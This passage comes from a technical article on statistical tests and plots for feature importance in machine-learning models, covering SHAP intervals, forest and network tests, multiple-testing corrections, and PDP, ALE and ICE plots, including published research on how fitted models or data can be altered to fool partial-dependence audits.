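The null hypothesis is that adding the feature to any subset of the selected features, including the empty one, doesn't change the loss. A feature that adds nothing to the others can violate this null because it is correlated with a useful feature. The score is never negative, so it doesn't show the direction of the effect.

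### Confidence intervals for SHAP importance

*Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis, 2026) constructs confidence intervals for the average absolute and average squared SHAP values. These averages are defined using the ideal prediction function, so they describe the population rather than a fitted model. A feature that the ideal function doesn't use has SHAP values of zero, however strongly it is correlated with the others. If features are independent and their effects add up, the average squared SHAP value is the variance of the feature's contribution, so a U-shaped effect and a straight-line effect with the same variance have the same importance.

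Squaring the SHAP values of a fitted model and averaging them gives a biased estimate, because errors in the model carry over directly into the average. Whitehouse and colleagues add one correction for errors in the estimated SHAP values and another for errors in the underlying predictions. With these corrections, the error in the SHAP values only has to shrink faster than n^(−1/4), with similar conditions on the other estimates. Averaging the absolute SHAP value |φ| takes an extra step, because |φ| has a sharp corner at zero. The researchers replace it with the smooth function |φ|·tanh(b·|φ|) and increase b with the sample size, so that the function approaches |φ|. This requires somewhat more accurate estimates.

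The theory requires that the combinations of values used to fill in missing features can occur in the population, so it would not cover Hooker and Mentch's example of a model with both sex and pregnancy as features. It also has the familiar problem that the estimate for a useless feature, whose true value is zero, does not follow a bell curve. Whitehouse and colleagues suggest setting a minimum for the estimated variance, which keeps the interval valid but can make it too wide.

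### Tests for one kind of model

Mentch and Hooker, in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Random Forests via Confidence Intervals and Hypothesis Tests* (2016), put a confidence interval around a forest's prediction for a single case. Each tree trains on a random subsample of k cases out of n. If k grows more slowly than √n, the average over enough trees approximately follows a bell curve with variance

(k²/n)·ζ_1 + (1/B)·ζ_k,

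where B is the number of trees, ζ_k is the variance of a single tree's prediction, and ζ_1 is the covariance between two trees whose subsamples share one case. Growing more trees reduces only the second term. The interval is for the forest's expected prediction, so if forests of this kind smooth over a sharp bend, the interval is centered on the smoothed value and may miss the true one.

To test a feature, Mentch and Hooker grow one forest with it and one without, then compare their predictions for N chosen cases. If d is the list of differences and Σ is their estimated covariance matrix, the statistic is

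dᵀ Σ⁻¹ d.

Under the null hypothesis that the two forests have the same expected predictions for all N cases, this statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with N degrees of freedom. Positive and negative differences cannot cancel, so the test can detect a U-shaped effect. But N must be small because the covariance matrix quickly becomes hard to estimate as N grows. The test by Coleman and colleagues avoids this limitation.

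For neural networks, Horel and Giesecke's *Significance Tests for Neural Networks* (2020) uses the average squared gradient,

(1/n) × Σ (∂f/∂x_j)²,

where the gradient is the local slope of the fitted function f. The null hypothesis is that the true function is flat in X_j everywhere. Under technical conditions, the statistic's large-sample distribution under the null is a weighted sum of chi-squared variables. The theory covers networks with a single hidden layer, and the feature must be continuous to have a gradient. Squaring prevents cancellation but removes the sign. If X_j follows a standard bell curve, the function X_j² has an average squared gradient of 4, and so does a straight line with a slope of 2 or −2.

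A simpler option for a small network is a Wald test of whether all the weights that connect a feature to the hidden layer are zero. If they are, the feature cannot affect the predictions, so this hypothesis is meaningful even though a single weight is not. If w is the list of q weights and V is their estimated covariance matrix, the statistic wᵀ V⁻¹ w approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with q degrees of freedom. The main condition is that the network has no redundant hidden units. If a hidden unit has no effect on the output, the weights leading into it can take any value without changing the predictions, so the data cannot determine them and the chi-squared distribution no longer applies. Large modern networks almost never meet this condition.

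## Why do different tests disagree about the same feature?

Tests disagree mainly because they have different null hypotheses, often about different targets of inference. The choice of model, the random split of the data and the correction for testing several features also change the p-value, sometimes by more than the choice of test does.

### Three verdicts on a useless feature

Burk and colleagues apply three kinds of test to their simulation with features x1 to x4. It has 5,000 cases, and the outcome is 2·x1 + x3 plus a little noise. Feature x2 has a correlation of 0.8 with x1 but no effect of its own, and x4 is unrelated to everything. All three tests found x1 and x3 highly significant. They gave these p-values for the two useless features:

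| Test | Model and measure of fit | x2 | x4 | Adjustment for several tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffling, t-test over ten splits | Boosted trees, R² | 0.0037 | – | None |
| Conditional predictive impact | Random forest, squared error | 0.11 | 0.40 | Benjamini-Hochberg |
| Refitting, Wilcoxon test | Random forest, squared error | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 2 × 10⁻³³ | Bonferroni |

The refitting p-values apply to the losses of particular pairs of forests on one test set, not to the population. For x4, the null hypothesis is that the forest trained without it typically predicts as well as the forest trained with it. Burk and colleagues do not explain why this hypothesis is false when x4 is pure noise. The likely cause is the default setting mentioned earlier, which gives each split fewer candidate features once a column is removed. A researcher could check this by shuffling x4 before retraining instead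 of dropping it, which would keep the number of columns the same.

The conditional predictive impact replaces a feature with its knockoff to test the null hypothesis of conditional independence in the population. This null is true for both x2 and x4, and the test does not reject it for either.

The shuffling test tests the learning procedure. Its null hypothesis is that boosted trees trained on samples of this size predict equally well on average whether or not x2 is shuffled. This null is false when the trees sometimes split on x2 instead of x1, even though x2 is useless in the population.

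However, the gap between the p-values of 0.0037 and 0.11 is weaker evidence of this difference than it looks. Shuffling x2 lowered R² by 0.00108 (standard error 0.00028). Since the outcome has a variance of about 5.04, this is a rise in squared error of about 0.0054 (standard error 0.0014). The conditional predictive impact of x2 was 0.0036 (standard error 0.0026). These two estimates are well within sampling error of each other, and the p-values differ mostly because the standard errors do. One p-value is also two-sided and unadjusted, while the other is one-sided and adjusted.

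A fairer comparison uses the same kind of model and the same loss for each method. In a random forest, shuffling x2 raised the average squared error by 0.152, about 40 times the 0.0036 increase from knockoffs. Most of that gap must arise because shuffling breaks the link between x2 and x1.

### Agreement on significance, disagreement on size

The three methods agree that x1 matters but report very different importances for it. With random forests and squared error, the importance was 6.67 from shuffling, 3.06 from knockoffs and 0.75 from refitting. For the true function, each value follows from the slope of 2 and from the share of x1's variance that x2 cannot predict, which is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36:

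- Shuffling gives 2 × 2² × 1 = 8.
- Drawing a new value of x1 from its distribution given the other features gives 2 × 2² × 0.36 = 2.88. Knockoffs work slightly differently but should give a similar value.
- Refitting gives 2² × 0.36 = 1.44.

Reyero Lobo and colleagues prove that, with squared error and the ideal prediction functions, conditional replacement gives a feature exactly twice the importance that refitting does. Refitting in effect sets the unpredictable part of the feature's contribution to its average, while conditional replacement swaps in a fresh random draw, which adds the same variance again. An importance of 3 from conditional replacement can therefore mean the same as 1.5 from refitting.

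The refit importance of 0.75 is still too low, and it lies outside its own interval of 1.05 to 1.29. This is probably because 0.75 is the median of the loss differences, while the Wilcoxon interval is for the median of the averages of all pairs of differences. For squared errors as skewed as these, the median should be about 0.66, the median of the pair averages about 1.0 and the mean 1.44, so even a single method can give three different sizes for one feature.

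### Splits that share their training data

The shuffling test trained boosted trees on ten random subsamples and tested them on the remaining cases. Because these training sets overlap, the usual standard error is too small, and Nadeau and Bengio proposed a correction in 2003. If m splits give importances with a standard deviation of s, then

corrected standard error = s × √(1/m + n_test/n_train),

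where n_test and n_train are the numbers of test and training cases in each split. The usual formula has only the 1/m.

The software trains on two-thirds of the cases by default, so n_test/n_train is 0.5. With ten splits, the correction makes the interval √(0.6/0.1) = 2.4 times as wide. Without it, the t-statistic for x2 would have been about 9.5 instead of 3.9. With 1,000 splits, the correction would make the interval 22 times as wide. The uncorrected standard error shrinks towards zero as the number of splits grows, so a researcher could make almost any feature significant by adding splits, without collecting new data.

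The extra term depends on a guess about ρ, the correlation between the results of two splits. The exact term is ρ/(1 − ρ), which becomes n_test/n_train if ρ equals the share of cases used for testing. Nobody knows the real correlation, so the intervals' coverage is only approximate. Burk and colleagues add that the correction assumes normally distributed importance scores and that researchers have evaluated it mainly for shuffling. Applying it to other importance measures is experimental.

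Molnar and colleagues suggest about 15 splits, while Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues recommend 25, with 90% of the cases used for training in each. With the latter settings, the correction roughly doubles the width of the interval. Neither choice changes the quantity being tested, so a useless feature that the learning procedure tends to use can remain significant.

### The luck of a single split

Allen (2025), in *Inference for Interpretable Machine Learning*, lists dependence on a single random split as one of the main drawbacks of refit importance. Two researchers with the same data and code can get p-values of 0.01 and 0.20 because they used different random seeds. A researcher who tries several seeds and reports the smallest p-value will reject true null hypotheses too often.

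One valid remedy is to compute a p-value for each of many splits and double the median. If five splits give 0.003, 0.02, 0.03, 0.08 and 0.40, the median is 0.03 and the combined p-value is 0.06. The rule is valid however strongly the p-values depend on each other. Under the null, each p-value has at most a 2.5% chance of being 0.025 or lower, so on average at most 2.5% of them are that low. The median is that low only if at least half of them are, which can happen in at most 5% of datasets. Doubling the mean is also valid, but in this example it gives 0.21 because of the one large value.

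The price is lower power when the splits agree. If every split gave 0.04, the combined p-value would be 0.08.

Combining p-values makes the most sense when every split tests the same null, as in the tests of Dai and colleagues or Lundborg and colleagues. In the refit test of Lei and colleagues, each split trains a new pair of models and so tests its own null, which means a small combined p-value shows only that the feature helped in at least some of those pairs.

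Allen describes a way to avoid splitting the data. The researcher trains thousands of small models, each on a random subset of the cases and features. The prediction for a case is the average over the models that did not train on that case. Averaging only the models that also lacked feature X_j gives the prediction without X_j, so no refitting is necessary. The researcher then averages the difference in error over all cases and computes a normal confidence interval for it.

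The scores of different cases depend on almost the same data, so the usual proof does not apply. Allen's proof instead uses the fact that removing one case barely changes an average of many small models. Among other conditions, it requires that the number of cases used to train each small model grow more slowly than √n. The interval is for the importance of X_j to this collection of models trained on this dataset, so it does not directly test the population null either.

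### Many features, and features chosen first

The correction for testing several features can decide whether a result is significant. The t-statistic for the conditional predictive impact of x2 was 1.39, which gives an unadjusted p-value of about 0.083. The Benjamini-Hochberg method ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and multiplies each by the number of tests divided by its rank. (If a larger p-value ends up with a lower adjusted value than a smaller one, the method uses that lower value for both.) x2 ranked third among four features, so its adjusted p-value is 0.083 × 4/3 = 0.11. The Bonferroni method multiplies every p-value by the number of tests, which would give 0.33. An unadjusted p-value of 0.02 in the same position would be significant under Benjamini-Hochberg, at 0.027, but not under Bonferroni, at 0.08.

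Bonferroni limits the chance of even one false positive, while Benjamini-Hochberg limits the false discovery rate. Burk and colleagues recommend Bonferroni's kind of control for confirming a hypothesis and consider control of the false discovery rate often sufficient for exploration. Tests of several features on the same cases are rarely independent, and Benjamini-Hochberg is guaranteed to control the false discovery rate only under some kinds of dependence. The Benjamini-Yekutieli method controls it under any dependence by multiplying the Benjamini-Hochberg adjusted p-values by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k for k features, which is about 2.1 for four features and 5.2 for 100.

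In the software by Burk and colleagues, the Benjamini-Hochberg option adjusts the p-values but not the confidence bounds. A feature can therefore have a 95% bound above zero and an adjusted p-value above 0.05 in the same row of output.

A correction has to count every feature that could have been selected, unless the researcher made the selection on separate data. Lei and colleagues had to correct for only 17 tests because they had used the first half of their data to narrow 500 features to 17. If they had both picked and tested the 17 highest-scoring features on the second half, they would have had to correct for 500 tests or use selective inference. A correction also has to count every method the researcher tried. If a researcher runs three valid tests of one null at the 5% level and reports the smallest p-value, the false-positive rate can be as high as 15%.

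### Equally accurate models that use different features

Suppose the outcome is x1 plus noise with a variance of 1, and x2 is a useless feature that has a correlation of 0.99 with x1. Both features have a variance of 1. The table shows the expected squared error and the permutation importances for three linear models:

| Slope on x1 | Slope on x2 | Squared error | Importance of x1 | Importance of x2 |
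|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.000 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.005 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.010 | 0.18 | 0.97 |

The third model's error is only 1% higher than the first's, but it makes the useless feature look five times as important as the useful one. A researcher would need about 1,600 test cases before the difference in error typically reached two standard errors, and with less data could not reliably tell which model was better. An interval for the importance of x2 in any one model would not include this uncertainty about which model is better, because it is calculated with the model held fixed.

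Many different models can be equally accurate, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect. Ewald and colleagues describe several methods that take it into account. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2019) choose a class of models, such as decision trees, and report the lowest and highest importance of a feature among all the models in it whose loss is close enough to a benchmark. Every good model in the class relies on the feature if the lowest importance is well above zero, and none does if the highest is near zero. In the example, with a margin of 1%, the importance of x2 would range from 0 to about 1, so the models' accuracy cannot settle how important x2 is.

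The range of a feature's importance across good models depends on the class of models and on the margin, and a single unusual model can widen it. Donnelly and colleagues (2023) therefore estimate the whole distribution and attach confidence intervals to it. Ewald and colleagues note that these methods rest on the hope that some of the good models reflect the process that produced the data.

Averaging models is a simpler option. Reyero Lobo and colleagues cite a recent result by Paillard and colleagues that it is generally better to average the models' predictions and then compute importance than to compute each model's importance and average those. If we average the predictions of the first and third models above, the slope on x2 is 0.35 and its importance is 0.24. The average of the two separate importances is 0.49. The population importance of x2 is zero, so averaging the predictions comes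 closer in this case.

### Head-to-head comparisons

Ewald and colleagues compared shuffling and refitting on 731 days of bicycle rentals, using a random forest that explained 90% of the variation in the test data. Four features, including temperature and humidity, were among the top six under both methods, but in a different order. They conclude from the nonzero refit scores that six features, including temperature and wind speed, add information given the others. Their theorem supports this only for ideal prediction functions. With a default forest, a pure-noise feature can also get a nonzero refit score, as x4 did, so the conclusion needs a test of a hypothesis about the population.

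They also ran a simulation with 10,000 cases and a known answer. Features X1 and X2 were nearly identical and had nothing to do with the outcome. A linear regression with interactions explained 99.7% of the variation in the test data, but it contained the term 0.36·X1 − 0.36·X2, whose two parts cancel in the unshuffled data. Shuffling X1 breaks the cancellation and should raise the average squared error from 0.01 to about 0.27. Shuffling therefore marked both useless features as important, while refitting and conditional replacement did not.

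Refitting and conditional replacement identified only X5 as adding information given the other features, and Ewald and colleagues count this as correct. But X4 also adds a little, because their outcome is X4 + X5 + X4·X5 plus noise and X3 predicts X4 only imperfectly. The conditional importance of X4 should be about 1% of X5's, which is too small to notice on a chart but large enough for a powerful test to detect.

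Reyero Lobo and colleagues object that near-copies make any linear regression unreliable, so the example shows a problem with estimation, not with what shuffling is meant to measure. In their simulation, neighboring features had a correlation of 0.6. They trained boosted trees on 5,000 cases with ten features, at least 50 times. Refitting, conditional replacement and averaging the feature out of the predictions gave similar importances once rescaled. Shuffling gave a useless feature an importance of about zero. In some harder settings with a correlation of 0.9, neural networks and nearest-neighbor models gave useless features a small positive importance, which can still be highly statistically significant.

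Reyero Lobo and colleagues also added an artificial feature to the bicycle data that had a correlation of 0.9 with a combination of the real features but no further connection with rentals. Shuffling scored it at about zero. Refitting has the right target in theory, but its scores varied widely from run to run and were often not zero. The version of refitting by Williamson and colleagues estimates the two losses on separate halves of the data. Its scores for the real features varied so much that the researchers left it off one chart to keep the chart readable. A method with the right target can therefore give a worse answer on a particular dataset than one with a questionable target.

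Allen proposes a score that can help to explain why shuffling and refitting disagree about a pair of features:

interaction score = refit importance of X_j + refit importance of X_k − refit importance of the pair.

In the table of three linear models, removing x1 raises the error by 0.02, removing x2 doesn't change it, and removing both raises it by 1. The score is 0.02 + 0 − 1 = −0.98, and a negative score suggests that two features carry the same information. In the two-coin example, the outcome is 1 when exactly one coin lands heads, and removing either coin or both raises the squared error by 0.25. The score is 0.25 + 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.25, and a positive score indicates an interaction.

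The largest of these comparisons measures stability instead of correctness. Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025), in *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?*, used 25 public datasets for several tasks, including prediction. They split each dataset at random 100 times, retrained the models and compared the ten most important features from different splits. For each depth d from 1 to 10, they calculated the share of features common to two top-d lists, then averaged the ten shares. Identical lists score 1, and swapping the first two features lowers the score to 0.9.

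Many stability scores were low. On one genetic dataset, shuffling with a random forest scored above 0.9, while every other method scored below 0.3. On average, importances from forests were the most stable, and Shapley values and neural-network methods were the least stable. A ridge-penalized logistic regression scored 0.81 on one dataset with more features than cases and 0.22 on another. Methods also often disagreed on the same split, even when their predictions were about equally accurate.

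The scores are hard to compare across datasets because two random rankings of 13 features would score about 0.42, while two random rankings of 4,088 would score almost zero. Low scores are also unsurprising when hundreds of correlated genes could fill the ten places, and they do not show that a test of any one gene is invalid. A method can make the same mistake on every split, so a high score does not show that its ranking is right.

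Gan and colleagues also checked whether more accurate models have more stable rankings. Within datasets, they found a significant association in only two. One was a dataset with 71 cases and 4,088 genes, where neural networks did badly on both accuracy and stability. Across datasets, no method showed a significant association after a Bonferroni correction. Each comparison had few data points, so the tests could have missed a moderate association. But the results show that high accuracy doesn't guarantee a stable ranking.

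## What do plots of a fitted model show, and where do they mislead?

A plot of the fitted function shows where predictions rise, fall, bend or level off across a feature's range. An importance score or a p-value doesn't show this. But plots can mislead when features are correlated or interact, and they usually include no measure of sampling error. Someone who controls the model or the data can also make a plot look flat even when the model relies heavily on the feature.

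### Partial dependence and ICE curves

Suppose a model predicts the extra yield from fertilizing six fields. Farmers who use more fertilizer also water more, and the fitted function is fertilizer × water.

| Field | Fertilizer (bags) | Water (units) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| C | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| D | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| E | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| F | 2.8 | 3.5 |

An individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve keeps one case's other features as they are and varies only X_j:

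ICE_i(x) = f(x, x_i,-j).

*Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues, 2014) introduced these curves, with one drawn for every case. Field A's curve is a straight line with slope 0.5, and field F's has slope 3.5.

The partial dependence plot (PDP) is older and comes from Friedman (2001), in *Greedy function approximation*. It is the average of the ICE curves:

PDP(x) = (1/n) × Σ f(x, x_i,-j).

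The average field gets 2 units of water, so the PDP is 0, 2, 4 and 6 at 0, 1, 2 and 3 bags. Each value requires a prediction for every field at the same amount of fertilizer. The value at 3 bags therefore includes a prediction for field A with 3 bags and hardly any water, a combination no farmer in the data has tried.

### Accumulated local effects

Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, proposed a curve that avoids such combinations, and later published it in a journal with Zhu. The accumulated local effects (ALE) curve takes four steps:

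1. Divide the feature's range into intervals, usually with about the same number of cases in each.
2. For each case in an interval, predict the outcome with X_j at the upper end and at the lower end, keeping the other features fixed, and take the difference.
3. Average the differences within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from left to right.

If z_(k−1) and z_k are the ends of interval k, which contains n_k cases, then

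ALE(x) = Σ over intervals k up to x of (1/n_k) × Σ over cases i in interval k of [ f(z_k, x_i,-j) − f(z_(k−1), x_i,-j) ].

With three intervals, the six fields give these values:

| Interval (bags) | Fields | Change for each field | Average change | ALE at upper end | PDP at upper end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | A, B | 0.5, 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 to 2 | C, D | 1.5, 2.5 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 to 3 | E, F | 2.5, 3.5 | 3 | 6 | 6 |

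A final step shifts the ALE curve to average zero over the cases, here by subtracting 3.33 from every value, which doesn't change its shape. Both curves rise by 6 in total, but the PDP is straight and the ALE curve gets steeper. If water were unrelated to fertilizer, the average water would be about 2 in every interval and the curves would have the same shape.

The ALE curve never uses a prediction for field A at 3 bags. Suppose the model, with no similar fields to learn from, predicted 31.5 there instead of 1.5. The PDP at 3 bags would rise from 6 to 11, while the ALE curve would stay the same.

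A simpler way to avoid impossible combinations is to average the predictions for the cases near each value of X_j. But heavily fertilized fields would then look productive partly because farmers water them more. Taking differences within the same field removes any part of the prediction that depends on water alone. For example, if the function were x1 + x2², the x2² term would cancel in every difference for x1.

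ALE also takes less computation than a PDP. It needs two predictions per case regardless of the number of intervals, while a PDP with 50 points needs 50 per case.

### SHAP dependence plots

A SHAP dependence plot is a scatterplot with one point per case. The horizontal axis is the feature's value, and the vertical axis is its Shapley value, the feature's share of that case's prediction. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) offered it as an alternative to the PDP. Vertical spread among points with the same feature value is a sign of interactions. Coloring the points by a second feature can help show which feature is involved.

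Suppose two fields each got 2.5 bags of fertilizer, one with 2.5 units of water and the other with 3.5. The average field gets 1.5 bags, and the extra bag is worth 1 more in the wetter field. If the software fills in missing features with values from the six fields, the two Shapley values for fertilizer differ by only 0.5, because the calculation splits the interaction equally between fertilizer and water.

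A single Shapley value therefore mixes a feature's own effect with its interactions, as *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) points out. Lundberg and colleagues separate the two with SHAP interaction values, a table of contributions for every pair of features. Subtracting a feature's interaction shares from its Shapley value leaves its main effect.

### What a plot adds to a score

In an earlier example, a feature had no effect up to 0.8 and raised the outcome by 10 above that. The PDP of a model that had learned this would be a flat line with a step at 0.8, showing the threshold, the direction and the height of the jump.

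A plot can also show where the data are thin. Goldstein and colleagues mark each ICE curve with a dot at the case's actual feature value, and the rest of the curve shows predictions for cases that nobody observed. They tried this on 1,000 simulated cases in which two features were never both positive. A random forest still predicted a rising outcome where both were positive, but the curves had no dots in that region.

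The dots were useful on real data too. Goldstein and colleagues trained a neural network to predict tasters' scores for 5,000 Portuguese white wines. For many low-alcohol wines, the predicted score fell and then rose as pH increased. There were no dots where the score rose, so the rise is probably an extrapolation from the stronger wines, whose predicted scores rose with pH.

### When features are correlated

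Apley compared partial dependence plots (PDPs) and accumulated local effects (ALE) curves on 200 simulated cases in which two features, x1 and x2, were nearly equal. The outcome was x1 + x2² plus noise, so the correct curves were a straight line for x1 and a parabola for x2. Apley trained a small neural network on these data and repeated this with 50 new datasets. The ALE curves were close to the truth every time, but many of the PDPs were too inaccurate to be of much use for understanding either effect.

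The networks explained between 96.5% and 97.5% of the variance in cross-validation, close to the theoretical limit of about 97.2% set by the noise. High accuracy doesn't make a PDP trustworthy, because accuracy is measured only where there are data, and the PDP also depends on predictions outside those regions.

A researcher with one dataset would have seen only one of the PDPs from the 50 repeats, and could not have told from it how much the others differed. To show this, the curve needs a band that reflects variation in the fitted model as well as in the cases used to draw the plot.

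ALE curves have a different problem. In each of the six fields, every extra bag of fertilizer adds the same amount to that field's prediction. The ALE curve still gets steeper, but only because each interval's changes come from different fields, and the fields on the right get more water. A reader might wrongly conclude that each extra bag is worth more than the last. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2024), in *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning*, warn that an ALE curve is valid only locally, within each interval. The curve rises by 6 in total from 0 to 3 bags, but the same change would add 1.5 to the prediction for field A and 10.5 for field F.

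Apley considers a similar case where the fitted function is x1·x2 and both features are standard normal with correlation ρ. The PDP for x1 is zero everywhere. By Apley's definition, the ALE curve is ρ(x1² − 1)/2, although the 2016 paper gives twice this. With a positive correlation, the ALE curve is U-shaped, even though the prediction for any individual case is a straight line in x1. Apley considers it unclear whether either curve means much here and recommends looking at the two features together.

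Statisticians disagree about which average curve is better. Xin and colleagues cite Grömping, who argues that the PDP is conceptually sounder. When the fitted function is a product of one part that depends on X_j and another that doesn't, the PDP has the shape of the first part even if the features are correlated. The ALE curve is guaranteed to have that shape only if the features are independent. In the fields example, the PDP's straight line is the right shape. The PDP seems better when the fitted function can be trusted for unusual combinations of features, but flexible models often can't be trusted there, and ALE is then safer.

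### When the effect differs between cases

PDP and ALE curves both show averages, so they can hide interactions. In a simulation by Goldstein and colleagues, a feature had a slope of −5 when another feature was negative and +5 otherwise. The PDP for boosted trees trained on 1,000 cases was almost flat, but the ICE curves formed two clear groups, one rising and one falling. An ALE curve would also have been roughly flat, because the features were independent and the opposite slopes would have canceled within each interval.

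ICE curves often start at different heights, which makes their shapes hard to compare. Goldstein and colleagues also draw a centered version, which subtracts each curve's value at one end of the range so that all the curves start from the same point. If the feature doesn't interact with the others in the fitted function, the centered curves lie on top of one another. A third version plots the slope of each curve, which shows where along the range the interactions occur.

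They used all three on a random forest for Boston house values. The PDP for the share of old houses was nearly flat, but the centered curves spread out by up to 14% of the range of house values. The slopes were close to zero until the share reached about 60%, and then some were positive and others negative. Coloring the curves by number of rooms suggested that they diverged because older housing went with higher predicted values in areas with larger homes and lower ones in areas with smaller homes. Watson and Wright suspected the same interaction in their own analysis of these data.

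In a trial with 156 depressed patients, a standard linear analysis found no significant difference between cognitive therapy and the drug paroxetine. Goldstein and colleagues fitted a flexible tree model to the patients' symptom scores after treatment. The partial dependence plot (PDP) for treatment was flat, but the predicted difference for individual patients ranged from 3 points in favor of one treatment to 3 points in favor of the other, which they call highly clinically significant. Married patients generally had better predictions with therapy, and unmarried patients with the drug. Some of the interactions that an individual conditional expectation (ICE) plot shows in the fitted model may be noise, since 156 patients are few for a model with 37 features besides treatment.

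### Plots that someone has tampered with

According to Xin and colleagues, the US National Association of Insurance Commissioners expects insurers that set prices with tree-based models to supply plots of each feature's effect. Xin and colleagues show how an insurer could flatten the PDP for a sensitive feature, such as age, while leaving most customers' prices unchanged.

The attack exploits the impossible combinations. A classifier learns to tell real cases from artificial ones, in which every feature takes a random value independently of the others. The altered model uses the original prediction for any case that looks real and a made-up value for any case that doesn't. At each point on the plot, the made-up value is

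(desired height − (1 − λ) × average prediction for realistic cases) / λ,

where λ is the share of cases that look artificial at that point. Suppose a model predicts an average of 0.16 claims for realistic cases with a driver aged 20, and 40% of the cases look artificial at that age. To lower the PDP to 0.10, the model must return (0.10 − 0.6 × 0.16)/0.4 = 0.01 for the artificial ones.

Xin and colleagues simultaneously flattened the curves for driver age and vehicle value in a model of 99,918 French car insurance records. They did the same for age and race in a model that predicts reoffending from data on 5,855 people in Florida. The curve for driver age was easy to manipulate because age had a correlation of 0.92 with how long the driver had held a license, which makes many combinations of the two impossible.

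The attack doesn't require strong correlations. In a simulation with six features, every pair had a correlation of 0.3. The first feature had a true slope of 1 and the sixth had no effect. The attack made the first feature's curve roughly flat and gave the sixth's a slope of about 2, while leaving 92% of the predictions for real cases unchanged. Some of the changed predictions were extreme, so an auditor who examined individual predictions might notice them. The attack also assumes that the auditor can't read the model's code.

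ICE curves can expose the attack because the made-up values produce strange jumps in individual curves. In the reoffending data, this worked only when the plot included every curve. Plots showing only the average and the 10th and 90th percentiles, a common way to reduce clutter, hid much of the evidence. Xin and colleagues advise against using PDPs to show that a model is fair.

Baniecki, Kretowicz and Biecek (2021), in *Fooling Partial Dependence via Data Poisoning*, keep the model fixed and change the data used to compute the plot. In the six-field example, the slope of the PDP is the average amount of water, so halving every value in the water column would halve the slope without any change to the model or the fertilizer column. Their algorithm makes many small random changes to the features not being plotted and keeps those that move the curve towards a chosen shape. For neural networks,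 they use a faster method based on gradients.

In a model that predicts heart disease, they made the curve for age either rise or fall by altering only two of the other 12 features. They measured the change in the data with the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The average distance was 0.027 for the rising curve and 0.021 for the falling one, which they say might seem insignificant. But if those averages include the 11 unaltered features, the average for the two altered ones was about 0.18 for the rising curve and 0.14 for the falling one, which would be easier to spot. In the same model, altering three features either hid the effect of sex or exaggerated it. An auditor with the original data could detect all of these manipulations by redrawing the plot.

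The PDPs of more complex models were often easier to manipulate. For boosted trees on the heart data, the largest distortion Baniecki and colleagues could produce, measured as a squared distance, was about 300 times as large with 320 trees as with 10. For random forests, the largest distortion fell by about four-fifths over the same range, perhaps because averaging more trees makes the predictions more stable. If a model has no interactions, the other features can move its PDP up or down but cannot change its shape.

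### Telling a pattern from noise

People readily see patterns in noise, a tendency that Wickham, Cook and colleagues call apophenia in *Graphical inference for infovis*. Even an accurate plot of a good model can therefore mislead. A researcher who notices crossing ICE curves needs to know how much crossing would appear if there were no interaction.

In *Statistical Inference for Exploratory Data Analysis and Model Diagnostics*, Buja, Cook and colleagues (2009) turn the viewer's judgment into a test modeled on a police lineup. A computer generates 19 decoy datasets for which the null hypothesis is true, plots them in the same way as the real data, and puts the real plot in a random position among them. A viewer who hasn't seen the real plot picks the one that looks most different. If the null is true, the real data are one more draw from the same distribution as the decoys, so the chance of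 picking the real plot is 1 in 20 and a correct pick has a p-value of 0.05.

The viewer doesn't have to decide in advance what to look for, because the decoys give the same viewer just as much opportunity to be fooled.

Each viewer can take the test only once for a given dataset, since anyone who has seen the real plot may recognize it. Buja and colleagues suggest recruiting several viewers and calculating a combined p-value from the number who pick the real plot. With five viewers, the chance that at least three guess correctly is about 0.001. This figure is valid only if the viewers choose independently, which is doubtful. If the real plot were the strangest of the 20 by luck alone, most viewers might pick it, and their agreement would add little evidence.

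They also describe a training exercise, named after the Rorschach inkblot test, in which an analyst looks at plots of pure noise and reports any discoveries. The share of plots in which the analyst reports a discovery is an estimate of that analyst's false-positive rate, but the exercise doesn't hold the rate at 5%.

Goldstein and colleagues use the lineup to test whether an interaction in an ICE plot also exists in the population. The null hypothesis is that the effect of X_j is the same whatever the values of the other features. They create each decoy as follows:

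1. Fit a model without interactions between X_j and the other features, and calculate its residuals.
2. Shuffle the residuals or randomly flip their signs, then add them to that model's predictions to create new outcomes.
3. Train the original kind of model on the new outcomes and draw its ICE plot.

The decoys' curves can still cross, because a flexible model may learn interactions from noise. They show how much crossing to expect when no real interaction exists. If the first-step model fits badly, however, the real plot may stand out from the decoys for a reason other than an interaction.

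For the depression trial, Goldstein and colleagues report that the real plot was clearly identifiable among the 20, and they reject the null at the 5% level. This supports the view that the better treatment depends on the patient. But the p-value is valid only if the viewer has not already seen the real plot. Goldstein and colleagues had seen it, and their readers see it earlier in the paper. A valid test would need a new viewer, and even a correct pick would only just reach 0.05.

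The evidence from the wine data was weaker. Goldstein and colleagues thought a viewer could easily confuse the real pH plot with one of the decoys, even though the ICE plot alone had seemed to show a clear interaction between pH and alcohol.

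## How does a test of effect size and direction work?

Messner's *Hypothesis Testing and Machine Learning* (2023) describes a test that gives each feature in any kind of model an effect size, a direction and a p-value. The effect size comes from shuffling the feature, and the direction and p-value come from its accumulated local effects (ALE) curve. The effect size is a usable description of the fitted model, but the p-value is much weaker evidence than it looks because it depends on the number of points on the curve, not the number of people in the study.

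Messner wants social scientists to be able to replace linear regression with neural networks and still report strength, direction and significance in familiar terms.

### From a shuffled column to Cohen's f²

Cohen's f² is a standard effect size in regression. For a single feature it is

f² = (R² − R² without the feature) / (1 − R²),

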